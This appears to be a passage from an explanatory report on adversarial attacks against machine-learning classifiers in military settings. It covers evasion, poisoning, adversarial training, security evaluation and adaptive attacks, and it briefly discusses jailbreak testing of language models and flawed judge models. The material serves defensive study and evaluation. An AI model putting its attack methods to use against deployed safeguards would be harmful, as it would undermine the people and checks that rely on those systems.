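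Self-play works better in some games. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), researchers trained opponents to exploit Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version, Solly became harder to exploit the longer it trained against itself. Go is a vastly larger game, so self-play leaves far more of it unexplored. War is larger still, and an army that tests its detector only against disguises its own software generates may miss those an enemy would think of. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that programs trained by self-play can also become too specialised against one opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones.

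An enemy may also do something the training games didn't allow. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports experiments on small games, such as simplified poker, in which an attacker blocked some of a program's possible moves. Longer training did not help the programs recover, and an attacker who chose which moves to block did up to 4.8 times as much damage as one who blocked moves at random. This weakness differs from KataGo's because the attacker changed the rules, as a jammer does when it cuts a drone's radio link.

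Go is in some ways an easy case for the defender, because the rules are fixed, the attacker can only place stones or pass, and every game ends with a clear result. It is harder in another way, because the attackers could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, which a tank crew can't do with an army's detector. But the expert who beat KataGo online needed only a record of earlier games, and the ring attack has also beaten other Go programs.

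There seem to be no published win rates for attacks on newer versions. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He used ordinary play, so the match didn't test the weakness. A month later the former champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could still beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid and playing chaotic moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He may be right, but he gave no results to support the claim.

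### The retraining race

If no detector can withstand every new disguise, an army could accept some failures and retrain quickly after each one. Suppose the enemy changes the appearance of his vehicles every P days, and the army needs R days after each change to retrain its detector. The detector is out of date for the first R days of each period and current for the remaining P − R. The share of the time it is current is therefore

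1 − R/P,

or zero if R is at least P. No one has published real values for either number, so the figures in the table are only illustrations.

| Days to retrain (R) | Enemy changes every 30 days | Enemy changes every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 53% | 0% |
| 7 | 77% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% |

Faster retraining helps, but the enemy can cancel the gain by changing faster too. An army that cuts R from 14 days to 7 is no better off if the enemy cuts P from 30 days to 15. In the cut-off game at the start of this report, the learner updated its rule after every round and was still wrong every time, because the opponent also moved every round.

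Running the training program may be the quickest part of R. The army first has to notice that its detector is missing vehicles, which is hard when the missed ones leave no record. It then has to collect and label pictures of the new disguise, train and test the detector, and install it on its drones. Humphreys thought a detector would need thousands of pictures of Russia's striped lorries. If an army could collect and label 300 a day, 3,000 would take ten days. Skipping checks on new pictures would save time but make it easier for the enemy to poison the data.

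Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe a case in which even instant retraining on the same features would fail. If the opponent learns to imitate harmless cases perfectly, the defender needs to measure something new.

In the tank example, retraining can fall short even when the enemy's tanks imitate lorries imperfectly. After the enemy shifts every feature by 0.3, the tanks' weak features look much more like those of lorries. A detector retrained on unlimited examples of the disguised tanks would catch 92.5 per cent of them, compared with 99.4 per cent before the disguise. If the army takes 14 days to retrain and each later disguise does the same damage, the detector will catch about 71 per cent of tanks over a 30-day period. This differs from the 53 per cent of the time that the detector is current, because it still catches 46.8 per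 cent of tanks when it is out of date and misses some when it is up to date.

The model also assumes that every disguise is new. If the enemy has only five paint schemes and the army keeps pictures of each, the detector will be out of date for 14 days after each scheme first appears, or 70 days in total. The enemy will gain nothing by reusing a scheme. In the nine rounds of Go, KataGo likewise kept beating the earlier adversaries. But a single trick turned out to have many variations, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

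Disguises cost money as well. If the enemy has 1,000 lorries and repainting each one costs £200, a change every 30 days costs him about £2.4 million a year, and a change every 10 days costs £7.3 million. He also has to take the lorries off the road and find enough painters, so old and new patterns will overlap for a while. And unless he finds out when the army has updated its detector, he may repaint lorries whose old stripes still fooled it.

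## How can a system learn when it expects an opponent?

An army that retrains its detector only after the enemy has repainted his lorries will keep missing the newest disguise. It could prepare for changes it hasn't seen, but it usually has to assume something about the enemy to do so. Methods from game theory need the most information, because they predict what he will do from what he wants and what he gives up to make each change. Worst-case training needs only a limit on how far he can alter his vehicles. Some methods assume nothing about him, but they need the right answer after every prediction. The army can also choose data that are hard to fake.

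### Working out a spammer's best move

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as separate evidence and adds up the evidence for spam. The spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of genuine mail or replacing words typical of spam, and each change has a cost. He chooses the changes that get the message past the filter at the lowest total cost, as long as that cost is less than he stands to gain.

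The filter's designers can then work backwards. Write A(x) for the message the spammer sends when he starts from x. The probability that a spam message arrives looking like x′ is

P(x′ arrives | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′.

Suppose 1,000 spam messages and 100 genuine ones differ only in whether they contain the word "meeting". Spammers can add the word with almost no effort.

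| | Spam before | Spam after spammers add the word | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "meeting" | 20 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Doesn't contain it | 980 | 0 | 60 |

A standard filter trained on the earlier mail blocks messages without the word. At first it misses 20 spam messages and blocks 60 genuine ones. Once the spammers add the word, it misses all 1,000 spam messages and still blocks the same 60 genuine ones. A filter that expects this change blocks messages with the word, so it catches all the spam and blocks 40 genuine messages. That is half the 80 mistakes the standard filter made before the spammers reacted. The second filter works because the spammers' change was predictable and people writing genuine mail didn't make it.

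Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on messages to a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 genuine. Their simulated spammer could add or replace up to 20 words or, in another version, add up to 200 characters. The filters counted blocking a genuine message as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by standard filter | Spam missed by filter that expects him |
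|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter blocked at most one genuine message in any of these tests, and the standard filter blocked two. But the only spammer was simulated, and it behaved exactly as the filter's designers had assumed.

When the researchers let both sides keep responding to each other, the two never reached a stable outcome. In the example, once the filter treats "meeting" as a sign of spam, spammers stop adding it. The word then becomes a sign of genuine mail again, so spammers go back to using it. This cycle made the filter's results alternate between two levels, though the filter did much better than a standard one in every round.

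### When the defender has to guess

Dalvi and colleagues assume that the filter's designers and the spammer know each other's costs and gains. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, but they give efficient methods a spammer could use to learn enough about a simple classifier to get past it. The filter's designers have no comparable way to find out what the spammer earns.

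Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain by changing only its own. This is hard to compute because there are so many possible filters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 messages, and a filter can block or pass each one, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ filters. Dalvi and colleagues avoided the problem by letting each side make one move in reply to the other. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) simplifies it by showing that the equilibrium filters all compare a score with a threshold and have only a few settings, even when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective.

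In adversarial risk analysis, the defender describes her uncertainty about the attacker with probabilities, rather than assuming that both sides know the game. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) applies this to spam. The program draws a random guess at the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs about the filter, works out his best change to a message under that guess, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which he turns message x into x′ is used as the probability that he would do so, and the filter weights each possible original message by that probability.

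Suppose 70 per cent of the draws have spammers adding "meeting" and the rest have them doing nothing. The filter's estimate is then 706 spam messages with the word and 294 without it. Spam outnumbers genuine mail in both groups, so the filter blocks everything, including all 100 genuine messages. A filter built to assume that every spammer adds the word would block only 40 genuine messages but, if the 70 per cent guess is right, would let 294 spam messages through, making 334 mistakes compared with the first filter's 100. The second filter may still be the better choice if blocking a genuine message is much worse than missing spam.

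Naveiro and colleagues tested their method on 4,601 emails, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each spam message. Their filter classified over 90 per cent of messages correctly and beat a standard filter, even when the standard filter was tested on unaltered mail. This first test was easy because the spammer's real costs matched the average of the filter's estimates. The researchers then varied how likely the spammer thought he was to be caught. The filter that allowed for uncertainty did about as well as one based on game theory when he behaved roughly as game theory assumed, and better when he didn't. Its accuracy stayed above 87 per cent throughout. A filter that overstated the uncertainty did worse than one that assumed the right answer.

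How well a defence works can depend heavily on its assumptions about the attacker. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, tested a program that sorts computer files into three kinds of harmful software and one harmless kind, using 76 yes-or-no features. Its accuracy fell from 68 per cent on untouched files to 52 per cent after an attacker changed at most one feature of each harmful file. A defence that modelled what the attacker wanted raised accuracy to 66 per cent. With a simpler defence, which ignored the attacker's motive and treated every file one change away as an equally likely original, accuracy stayed at 52 per cent.

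All these calculations become slow when there are many possible originals. With 54 words and no limit on the spammer's changes, any message could have come from 2⁵⁴ possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. For image classifiers, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate attacks during training instead of trying to undo them afterwards.

### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training also alters the training examples, but it doesn't need to know what the opponent wants. It assumes that he will make whichever allowed change does the most damage. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, show that this is what remains of the Bayesian approach when the defender is certain which attack is coming. The aim is to find the settings θ that solve

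min over θ of E[max over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)].

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is about an altered input x + δ whose true label is y. The maximum inside the brackets is the loss when an opponent who sees the settings picks the worst change δ. The defender picks the settings that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

During training, the program takes a batch of examples and calculates, for each one, which direction of change to the input would raise the loss fastest. It moves the input a little in that direction, pulls it back if it has gone beyond the allowed limit, and repeats this several times. It then adjusts the classifier's settings to reduce the loss on the altered inputs and moves on to the next batch. If the program alters each input in ten steps, each adjustment of the classifier needs about eleven times as much computing as in ordinary training.

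We can work out the result for the 101-feature tank detector without running it. The detector computes a weighted sum of the features, so the opponent does the most damage by shifting every feature by 0.3 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. This pushes each weak feature's average past zero, so any positive weight on it makes the detector worse. A negative weight would be worse still, because the opponent would then shift the feature the other way. The best weight for each weak feature is therefore zero. The strong feature keeps its weight because its average stays on the correct side of zero.

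In general, the best weight for each feature is proportional to its average minus the allowed shift, or zero if the shift is larger than the average. The table shows how the limit used in training affects the share of tanks the detector catches.

| Limit on shifts in training | Undisguised tanks caught | Tanks shifted by 0.1 | Tanks shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.4% | 94.9% | 46.8% |
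| 0.1 | 99.1% | 95.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 88.5% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for the problem in which the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time. For a standard type of classifier, adversarial training gives 95 per cent accuracy on both ordinary and attacked cases, whereas with ordinary training the classifier gets almost every attacked case wrong. They also found that ordinary training worked on handwritten digits if they left out the features only weakly related to the label, and this took less computation than adversarial training.

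Making the classifier robust lowered its accuracy on undisguised tanks from 99.4 to 93.3 per cent. A similar loss occurs with real pictures. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on altered photographs was about eight percentage points less accurate on ordinary ones than an ordinarily trained network can be. But adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it can improve it when there are few training examples, probably because it stops the classifier from learning chance patterns. As they added examples, the benefit shrank and then became a loss.

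Training a classifier against a weak attack gives it little protection against a stronger one. Arce and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean digits and digits altered in a single step. It was right on 87 per cent of clean digits, compared with 96 per cent for an undefended classifier. Against a 50-step attack, it was right on 14 per cent and the undefended one on 6 per cent. Another classifier, trained on a mixture of attacks with some randomness in them, was right on 97 per cent of clean digits and 70 per cent of the attacked ones. The researchers built the single-step classifier themselves to compare with their own method, so its scores are a poor guide to what adversarial training can achieve.

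The defender also has to choose which changes to assume the opponent can make, which Tsipras and colleagues say depends on the application. Under the standard formula, the opponent can alter every example, lorries as well as tanks. An army might object that nobody has a reason to make a lorry look like a tank. If the army alters only the tanks in training, each weak feature keeps about one twenty-seventh of the strong feature's weight. The detector then catches 92.5 per cent of disguised tanks and 99.7 per cent of undisguised ones, but wrongly flags 7.5 per cent of lorries.

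Despite that improvement, this detector is vulnerable to decoys. If the enemy shifts every feature of his lorries by 0.3 towards the tank side, it will flag 45 per cent of them as tanks, while the detector trained for changes to both tanks and lorries would flag only 11.5 per cent. Neither version of training prepares a detector for an enemy who completely hides his tanks' engine heat.

### Learning without assuming a distribution

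An army that does not know enough to set any limit can still run several detectors side by side and shift its trust towards those that do well. The standard method for this is Hedge, which the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. It works for any sequence of cases, including one that an opponent has chosen.

Suppose a program has N prediction rules, each with a weight that starts at 1. In each round, the program picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's weight, and uses its prediction. After seeing the right answer, the program multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. A rule that keeps making mistakes soon has almost no weight.

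The guarantee comes from following the total weight W. Let p be the share of weight on the wrong rules in some round, which is also the program's chance of a mistake. After that round, W has shrunk to 1 − p(1 − e^(−η)) of its previous size, and this factor is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). Over T rounds, if the program makes L mistakes on average, W therefore ends up no larger than N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). But W can't be smaller than the weight of the best rule, which is e^(−ηL*) if that rule made L* mistakes. Putting the two together gives

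L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the regret. A large η makes the first term small and the second large, and the best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

With 10 detectors and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136, so each mistake cuts a detector's weight by about 13 per cent. The regret is at most √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. If the best detector makes 100 mistakes, Hedge will make no more than about 134 on average. Using 100 detectors instead of 10 raises the regret limit only to 48. With 10 detectors and 100,000 rounds, the limit is about 339, or one extra mistake every 295 rounds.

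The opponent may know all the weights, but he has to fix each case and its answer before the program makes its random choice. Hedge avoids the endless mistakes of the cut-off game because of this restriction and because it has only a few rules. Roussillon and Loiseau also give an online method for their spam-like game, with low regret that doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

However, Hedge requires the right answer after every round, including for the tanks the army missed, and armies rarely get this information. Even with low regret, Hedge can make many mistakes if all ten detectors are bad. If the best detector is wrong 400 times in 1,000, Hedge may be wrong 434 times.

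Low regret can even lead the army to use the worse of two detectors if the enemy reacts to its choices. Suppose detector A uses pictures taken from high up, and detector B uses close-ups from low-flying drones that tank crews can hear. The crews put up nets the day after they hear drones.

| Day | Tanks missed by A | Tanks missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| After the army used A | 20% | 10% |
| After the army used B | 60% | 50% |

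B misses fewer tanks than A every day, whatever happened the day before. Hedge will therefore settle on B, and the army will miss 50 per cent of the tanks. If the army had always used A, it would have missed only 20 per cent. Hedge's regret is still close to zero, because regret compares the detectors on the days that actually happened, when the nets were already up.

In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a better measure called policy regret. It compares the learner's losses with those it would have had if it had used one rule from the start and the opponent had reacted to that rule. They proved that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent could punish the learner forever for its choice in the first round.

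If the opponent remembers only recent rounds, the learner can keep the same rule for a block of rounds and judge it by the whole block. With blocks of 20 days, A would miss 60 per cent on the first day after a block of B and 20 per cent on the other 19, an average of 22 per cent. B would miss 10 per cent on its first day and 50 per cent afterwards, an average of 48 per cent. The army would now see that A is better, but it would learn more slowly, since 1,000 days contain only 50 blocks. Arora and colleagues show that when a method whose ordinary regret grows like T^(1/2) is used this way, its policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, after 1,000 rounds the policy regret would be 100, compared with an ordinary regret of about 32.

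### Features that are expensive to fake

If the enemy can easily alter everything a detector measures, a better method won't help, and the army needs different measurements. Suppose the enemy can shift each weak feature by up to 0.3 and hide its engine heat completely. Standard adversarial training would then give every feature a weight of zero, and the detector would be guessing.

Dalvi and colleagues give a simple test for whether an opponent will change his message. He divides the effect of each possible change on the score by its cost. If, even at the best of these ratios, moving the score to the cut-off would cost more than he stands to gain, he leaves the message alone. The defender can therefore discourage him by putting little weight on features that cost little to change.

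Suppose it costs £100 per unit to shift a weak feature with paint, and £20,000 per unit to shift engine heat with insulation. The enemy has to lower an average tank's score by 6.25 to reach the cut-off of the 101-feature rule. Since each weak feature has a weight of 0.2, this takes a total shift of 31.25 units, which costs £3,125 per tank. Against a rule that uses only engine heat, the enemy has to shift the heat by 1.5 units, which costs £30,000. These prices are invented, but an army could estimate real ones by trying to disguise its own tanks.

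Some features are hard for an opponent to change because changing them would defeat the purpose of the object. A missile launcher has to be long enough to carry its missile, and a tank has to be able to run its engine. An opponent can still hide such features, for example by parking the launcher in a shed so that its length can't be seen.

### Several sensors

An army with a camera, a heat sensor and a radar can force the enemy to fool more than one of them. How much this helps depends on how the army combines their results. Suppose each sensor recognises 90 per cent of tanks, wrongly flags 5 per cent of lorries as tanks, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

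| The army reports a tank if | Tanks caught | Tanks caught if the enemy blinds one sensor | Lorries flagged | Decoys flagged if they always fool one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor flags it | 99.9% | 99% | 14.3% | 100% |
| At least two flag it | 97.2% | 81% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| All three flag it | 72.9% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

If the army requires all three sensors to agree, the enemy has to build decoys that look like a tank, give off heat like one and reflect radar like one. But he can hide a real tank by defeating just one sensor. If detection by one sensor is enough, he has to hide the tank from all three, but a painted board will do as a decoy. Requiring two out of three forces him to defeat at least two sensors for either purpose, though the army will miss some tanks.

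These figures are optimistic because real sensors often fail together. Fog affects both ordinary and thermal cameras, and a barn hides a tank from almost every sensor. An enemy will look for such disguises because a single one fools several sensors.

Repeated observations can also make deception harder. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) studies an attacker who chooses a pattern of behaviour but not each observation. The defender sees n observations before deciding whether the behaviour is innocent. If the attacker can't copy innocent behaviour exactly, and some further conditions hold, the defender's probability of error at equilibrium falls exponentially as n grows, at the same rate as if the attacker had chosen the pattern that took the least effort.

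For example, suppose ordinary lorries travel at night on 30 per cent of days. Lorries that carry missiles have to avoid being seen, so they can't travel at night on fewer than 70 per cent of days. If the army watches a lorry for one day, it will misjudge it 30 per cent of the time. If it watches for 11 days and judges by what the lorry did on most of them, it will be wrong 7.8 per cent of the time, and after 21 days 2.6 per cent. To keep the army from telling the lorries apart, the enemy would have to move missiles by day more often and risk losing them. The calculation assumes that the army can follow the same lorry for three weeks and that its trips are independent of each other.

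### Robust estimators and trusted sources

A defender can guard against poisoning by limiting how much any one example affects the result. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest few per cent of the readings and averages the rest. Suppose the roadside sensor has 1,000 readings of 10, and the army discards the top 50 and the bottom 50. An enemy who changes ten readings to 1,000 doesn't change the trimmed mean, although he would nearly double the ordinary mean. If he changes 60, ten of them remain after trimming and the trimmed mean rises to 21.

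The opponent therefore needs more than 50 false readings to have any effect. The army could raise that number by discarding more readings, but it would also discard more true ones. The first pictures of a new missile launcher will look just as odd as poisoned pictures, and an automatic rule may discard both. Robust estimators are also poor protection against a hidden trigger, because the poisoned examples needn't have extreme values.

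Origin checks are based on who supplied an example rather than whether it looks strange. A camera can attach a digital signature to each picture it takes, a code that only someone with the camera's secret key can produce. The army can then tell which camera took the picture and whether anyone has altered it since. To insert a forged picture, an enemy has to steal a key or capture a camera. But he can still park a decoy in front of the camera, and the resulting picture will have a valid signature.

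A developer collecting documents from the web might accept no more than five from each site. An attacker would then need 50 sites to plant 250 documents. If a web address costs £10, he would pay £500, which would hardly deter a government. Accepting only sites at least five years old would make him plan ahead or buy existing sites. But the comments that Graf and colleagues studied would appear on other people's long-established sites, so checking the site's age wouldn't stop them. The developer would have to separate the comments from the rest of the page.

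It is even harder for the enemy to poison examples that the defender collected herself, like the 50 photographs that would have settled the question of the green and brown nets. He can do little except keep his tanks away from the photographers.

### Active probing

Passive data are collected at moments when the enemy may have expected to be watched. The army can instead choose when to look. Suppose a launcher crew must take down its nets for two hours a day to run the engine. If a drone flies over at noon every day, the crew will run the engine at another time and the drone will never see the launcher. If the drone comes once a day at a random time, it has a one in twelve chance each day of finding the nets down. Over 30 days, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − (11/12)³⁰, or about 93 per cent. The crew can reduce this risk only by running the engine less or by building a shelter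 large enough to run it inside.

Probing can also expose decoys. An inflatable launcher that looks real in photos taken from above may look wrong from the side, and it won't leave tracks in the mud or need fuel. To keep up the pretence, the enemy has to send people and lorries to visit it and move it every few days. He must either pay for 200 crews as well as 200 decoys, or let the army work out which launchers nobody visits.

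Each extra flight also uses fuel and risks a drone. The enemy can learn from the flights what the army is interested in, and may respond as the tank crews did to the low-flying drones. The army can hide some of this by sending a few flights to places it doesn't suspect, which also lets it check places where its detector has found nothing.

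## How can one test whether a system will hold against an opponent?

An army needs to know whether its defence works before the enemy does. Tests on old data can't show this, because they leave out the enemy's reaction to the new system. Someone has to attack the system for the army, and a weak attack can make a poor defence look strong.

### What old data can measure

Developers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They split their labelled examples into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. They then average the five scores. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that this method assumes future data will follow the same distribution as the collected data.

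For the 101-feature tank detector, all five scores would be close to 99.4 per cent. More data would only make the army more confident in that figure. With a million test vehicles, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. But the detector catches only 46.8 per cent of tanks once the enemy shifts every feature by 0.3.

Old data may include earlier attacks. If half the tanks in the army's pictures were under last year's nets, cross-validation would show how well the detector finds tanks under those nets, but not how well it would do against an enemy who tries something new. Training on older pictures and testing on the latest ones is better because it shows how quickly a detector goes out of date, but even the latest pictures were taken before the enemy had encountered the detector being tested.

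### Security evaluation curves

Biggio and colleagues propose a four-step test. The designers start by writing a threat model and using it to work out the opponent's best attack.

They then describe how the attack would change the data. Each class y becomes a mixture of altered and unaltered examples:

p(x | y) = a·p(x | y, altered) + (1 − a)·p(x | y, unaltered).

Here *a* is the share of the class that the opponent alters. The unaltered examples keep their old distribution. If the enemy disguises every tank and leaves his lorries alone, *a* is 1 for tanks and 0 for lorries.

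In the third step, the designers build training and test sets in these proportions, using simulated attacks to produce the altered examples. Finally, they train and test the classifier as usual, and repeat the process with stronger and stronger attacks. A plot of performance against attack strength is called a security evaluation curve.

The table gives points on the curves of three tank detectors from earlier sections. Each point is the share of tanks a detector catches when the enemy shifts every feature by the same amount.

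| Shift | 101 features, ordinary training | 101 features, trained for shifts of 0.1 | Engine heat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 95.7% | 91.9% |
| 0.2 | 78.2% | 85.5% | 90.3% |
| 0.3 | 46.8% | 65.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.4 | 17.4% | 39.5% | 86.4% |

Of the three detectors, the engine-heat detector performs worst on undisguised tanks but best once the enemy shifts the features by at least 0.2. To choose between them, the army still has to estimate how far the enemy can shift the features, because the curves don't show this.

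Biggio and colleagues found that an attack can similarly reverse the ranking of programs that detect intruders in network traffic. These programs learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. The researchers compared two versions, one of which fitted individual training examples more closely. The closer-fitting version was slightly better on clean data. But when an attacker added disguised examples of intrusions to the training data, that version learned to accept anything that resembled them, and it fell behind once they made up about 1 per cent of the total. The looser version's performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30 per cent.

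They also trained eight spam filters on 10,000 emails and tested them on the next 10,000. The eight performed almost equally well on unaltered mail. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knew each filter's weights and could add or disguise a limited number of words per message, starting with the words that mattered most. One filter, which used logistic regression and 20,000 words, did clearly better than the others. All eight failed completely after 30 to 50 changes per message.

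A third test examined a system that checks both a person's face and their fingerprint. Biggio and colleagues found that an impostor could get in by faking only one, although many people assume that both are needed. At a setting that accepts 90 per cent of genuine users and 0.1 per cent of impostors, a perfect copy of the genuine user's face worked 10 per cent of the time and a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70 per cent. The system combined the two scores, so a very good match on one could make up for a poor match on the other. Real fakes are rarely perfect, so these figures may be too pessimistic, but an army with several sensors should run the same check before assuming that the enemy must fool them all.

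A security evaluation curve covers only attacks that somebody thought to simulate. In their work on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues concede that such simulations don't account for unknown or changing aspects of the opponent, though they expect the simulations to make him work harder to find a weakness. A clumsy simulation can also make a vulnerable detector look safe, as would happen if the army tested its 101-feature detector with random shifts, which mostly cancel out.

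### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a strict standard, under which the attacker should start after the defence has been completely specified and be limited only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defence, it has to be attacked afresh.

Suppose the army alters its tank detector to report only "tank" or "not a tank" and hide the score. This does not change how the detector decides, but it now appears almost immune to a standard testing program, which changes one feature at a time by 0.3 and looks for a change in the answer. The most damaging single change, to engine heat, lowers the score by only 0.45, so the detector still catches 99.0 per cent of tanks. A tester who knows that the decision rule is unchanged will shift all the features together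 despite the lack of feedback, which lowers the catch rate to 46.8 per cent.

Some published defences failed for much the same reason. One made a network's output vary so erratically that attack programs could no longer calculate which small change to the input would do the most damage. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past it and twelve other defences from leading machine-learning conferences. They note that when the usual calculation fails, an attacker can sometimes use a method that needs only the classifier's outputs.

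Almost all the designers of the thirteen defences had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without working out how to adjust it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most of the defences gave no more protection than an ordinary classifier. Several designers had combined their idea with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

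The thirteen defences were not a random sample, because the researchers picked them to illustrate different ideas. But they say they reported every defence they picked, and all the designers who replied accepted that the attacks worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also reports that researchers had quickly found that the tests of most proposed defences were faulty or incomplete. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an attacker recorded his keystrokes and partly broke the defence two and a half hours after first opening the code, which he considered typical.

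The attackers in these studies could see everything about the defence, which an enemy usually can't. Their success shows that a weakness exists, but not how soon an enemy would find it. Still, the attacks disproved the designers' claims that their defences would withstand attackers with full knowledge.

Testers can also overestimate a system's strength by reporting the results of each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 pictures, and another fools it on a different 40. Each attack alone leaves the classifier with 60 per cent accuracy, but an opponent who can use either will choose whichever works on each picture, which leaves 20 per cent. Public rankings of attack programs, such as the one described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), help testers avoid weak tools. But Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no program can find adaptive attacks automatically,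 so an army that buys a standard set of tests will still need people who are good at devising attacks.

Developers have likewise overestimated some defences for language models, which failed when later researchers tested them more carefully.

### Are the problems becoming harder to test?

Testers can at least tell when a tank detector has made a mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even this is becoming difficult with large language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, and researchers can limit the attacker to small changes in pixel values. But a developer who wants a chatbot never to give harmful answers has no formal definition of "harmful" and no obvious way to limit what an attacker may type.

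Scoring the results is also harder. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack. If a defence filters answers with a program similar to the judge, it will get a nearly perfect score, even if both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat each other's tests. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may produce little real progress. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, helped break the thirteen image defences, and they consider even that simpler problem largely unsolved.

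Some researchers say that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of ordinary attacks but think that the worst case has barely improved. Others argue that several imperfect safeguards together may be good enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are harder for outsiders to test.

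A more serious objection is that the problems look harder because researchers have finally turned to realistic ones. Studies that limited how much an attacker could change an image's pixels gave precise results, but about attacks that no tank crew would use. A rough measurement of a realistic attack may be more useful. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can measure it exactly, but for scientific progress they want smaller, clearly defined problems.

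Their argument applies only partly to target recognition. Whether an object is a tank has a definite answer, and an army that runs its own trial knows that answer. But nobody can list everything a crew might do to hide a tank.

### The NIST taxonomy and GARD

The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for the first step of a security test, writing the threat model. It sorts attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it treats systems that predict separately from those that generate text or images. Designers can use it to check whether they have forgotten a kind of attack, and laboratories can use it to make sure they mean the same thing by "poisoning". It has no pass mark, so a company's claim to have considered every attack in the taxonomy doesn't show how many of them its system would survive.

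DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) tried to improve the tests themselves. The agency complains in *GARD* that existing defences work only against particular attacks, and that common measures of robustness may have little to do with security. GARD's researchers built a virtual testbed (Armory), a library of attacks and defences, a set of pictures for studying printed patches, and "test dummies" (examples of common approaches to defence).

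Researchers can use Armory to repeat the same test on different defences and to vary the scenario. That makes comparisons fairer, but DARPA (2021) describes Armory as a way to try defences against known attacks. A defence that does well in Armory may therefore still fail against an adaptive attack that nobody has yet designed.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, claimed that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal 2024 and nothing for the following year, because the programme was ending. Turek gave no figures for the defences' performance. They could have been the best available and still been poor, as the thirteen defences were.

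### SABER

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test complete military systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the AI.

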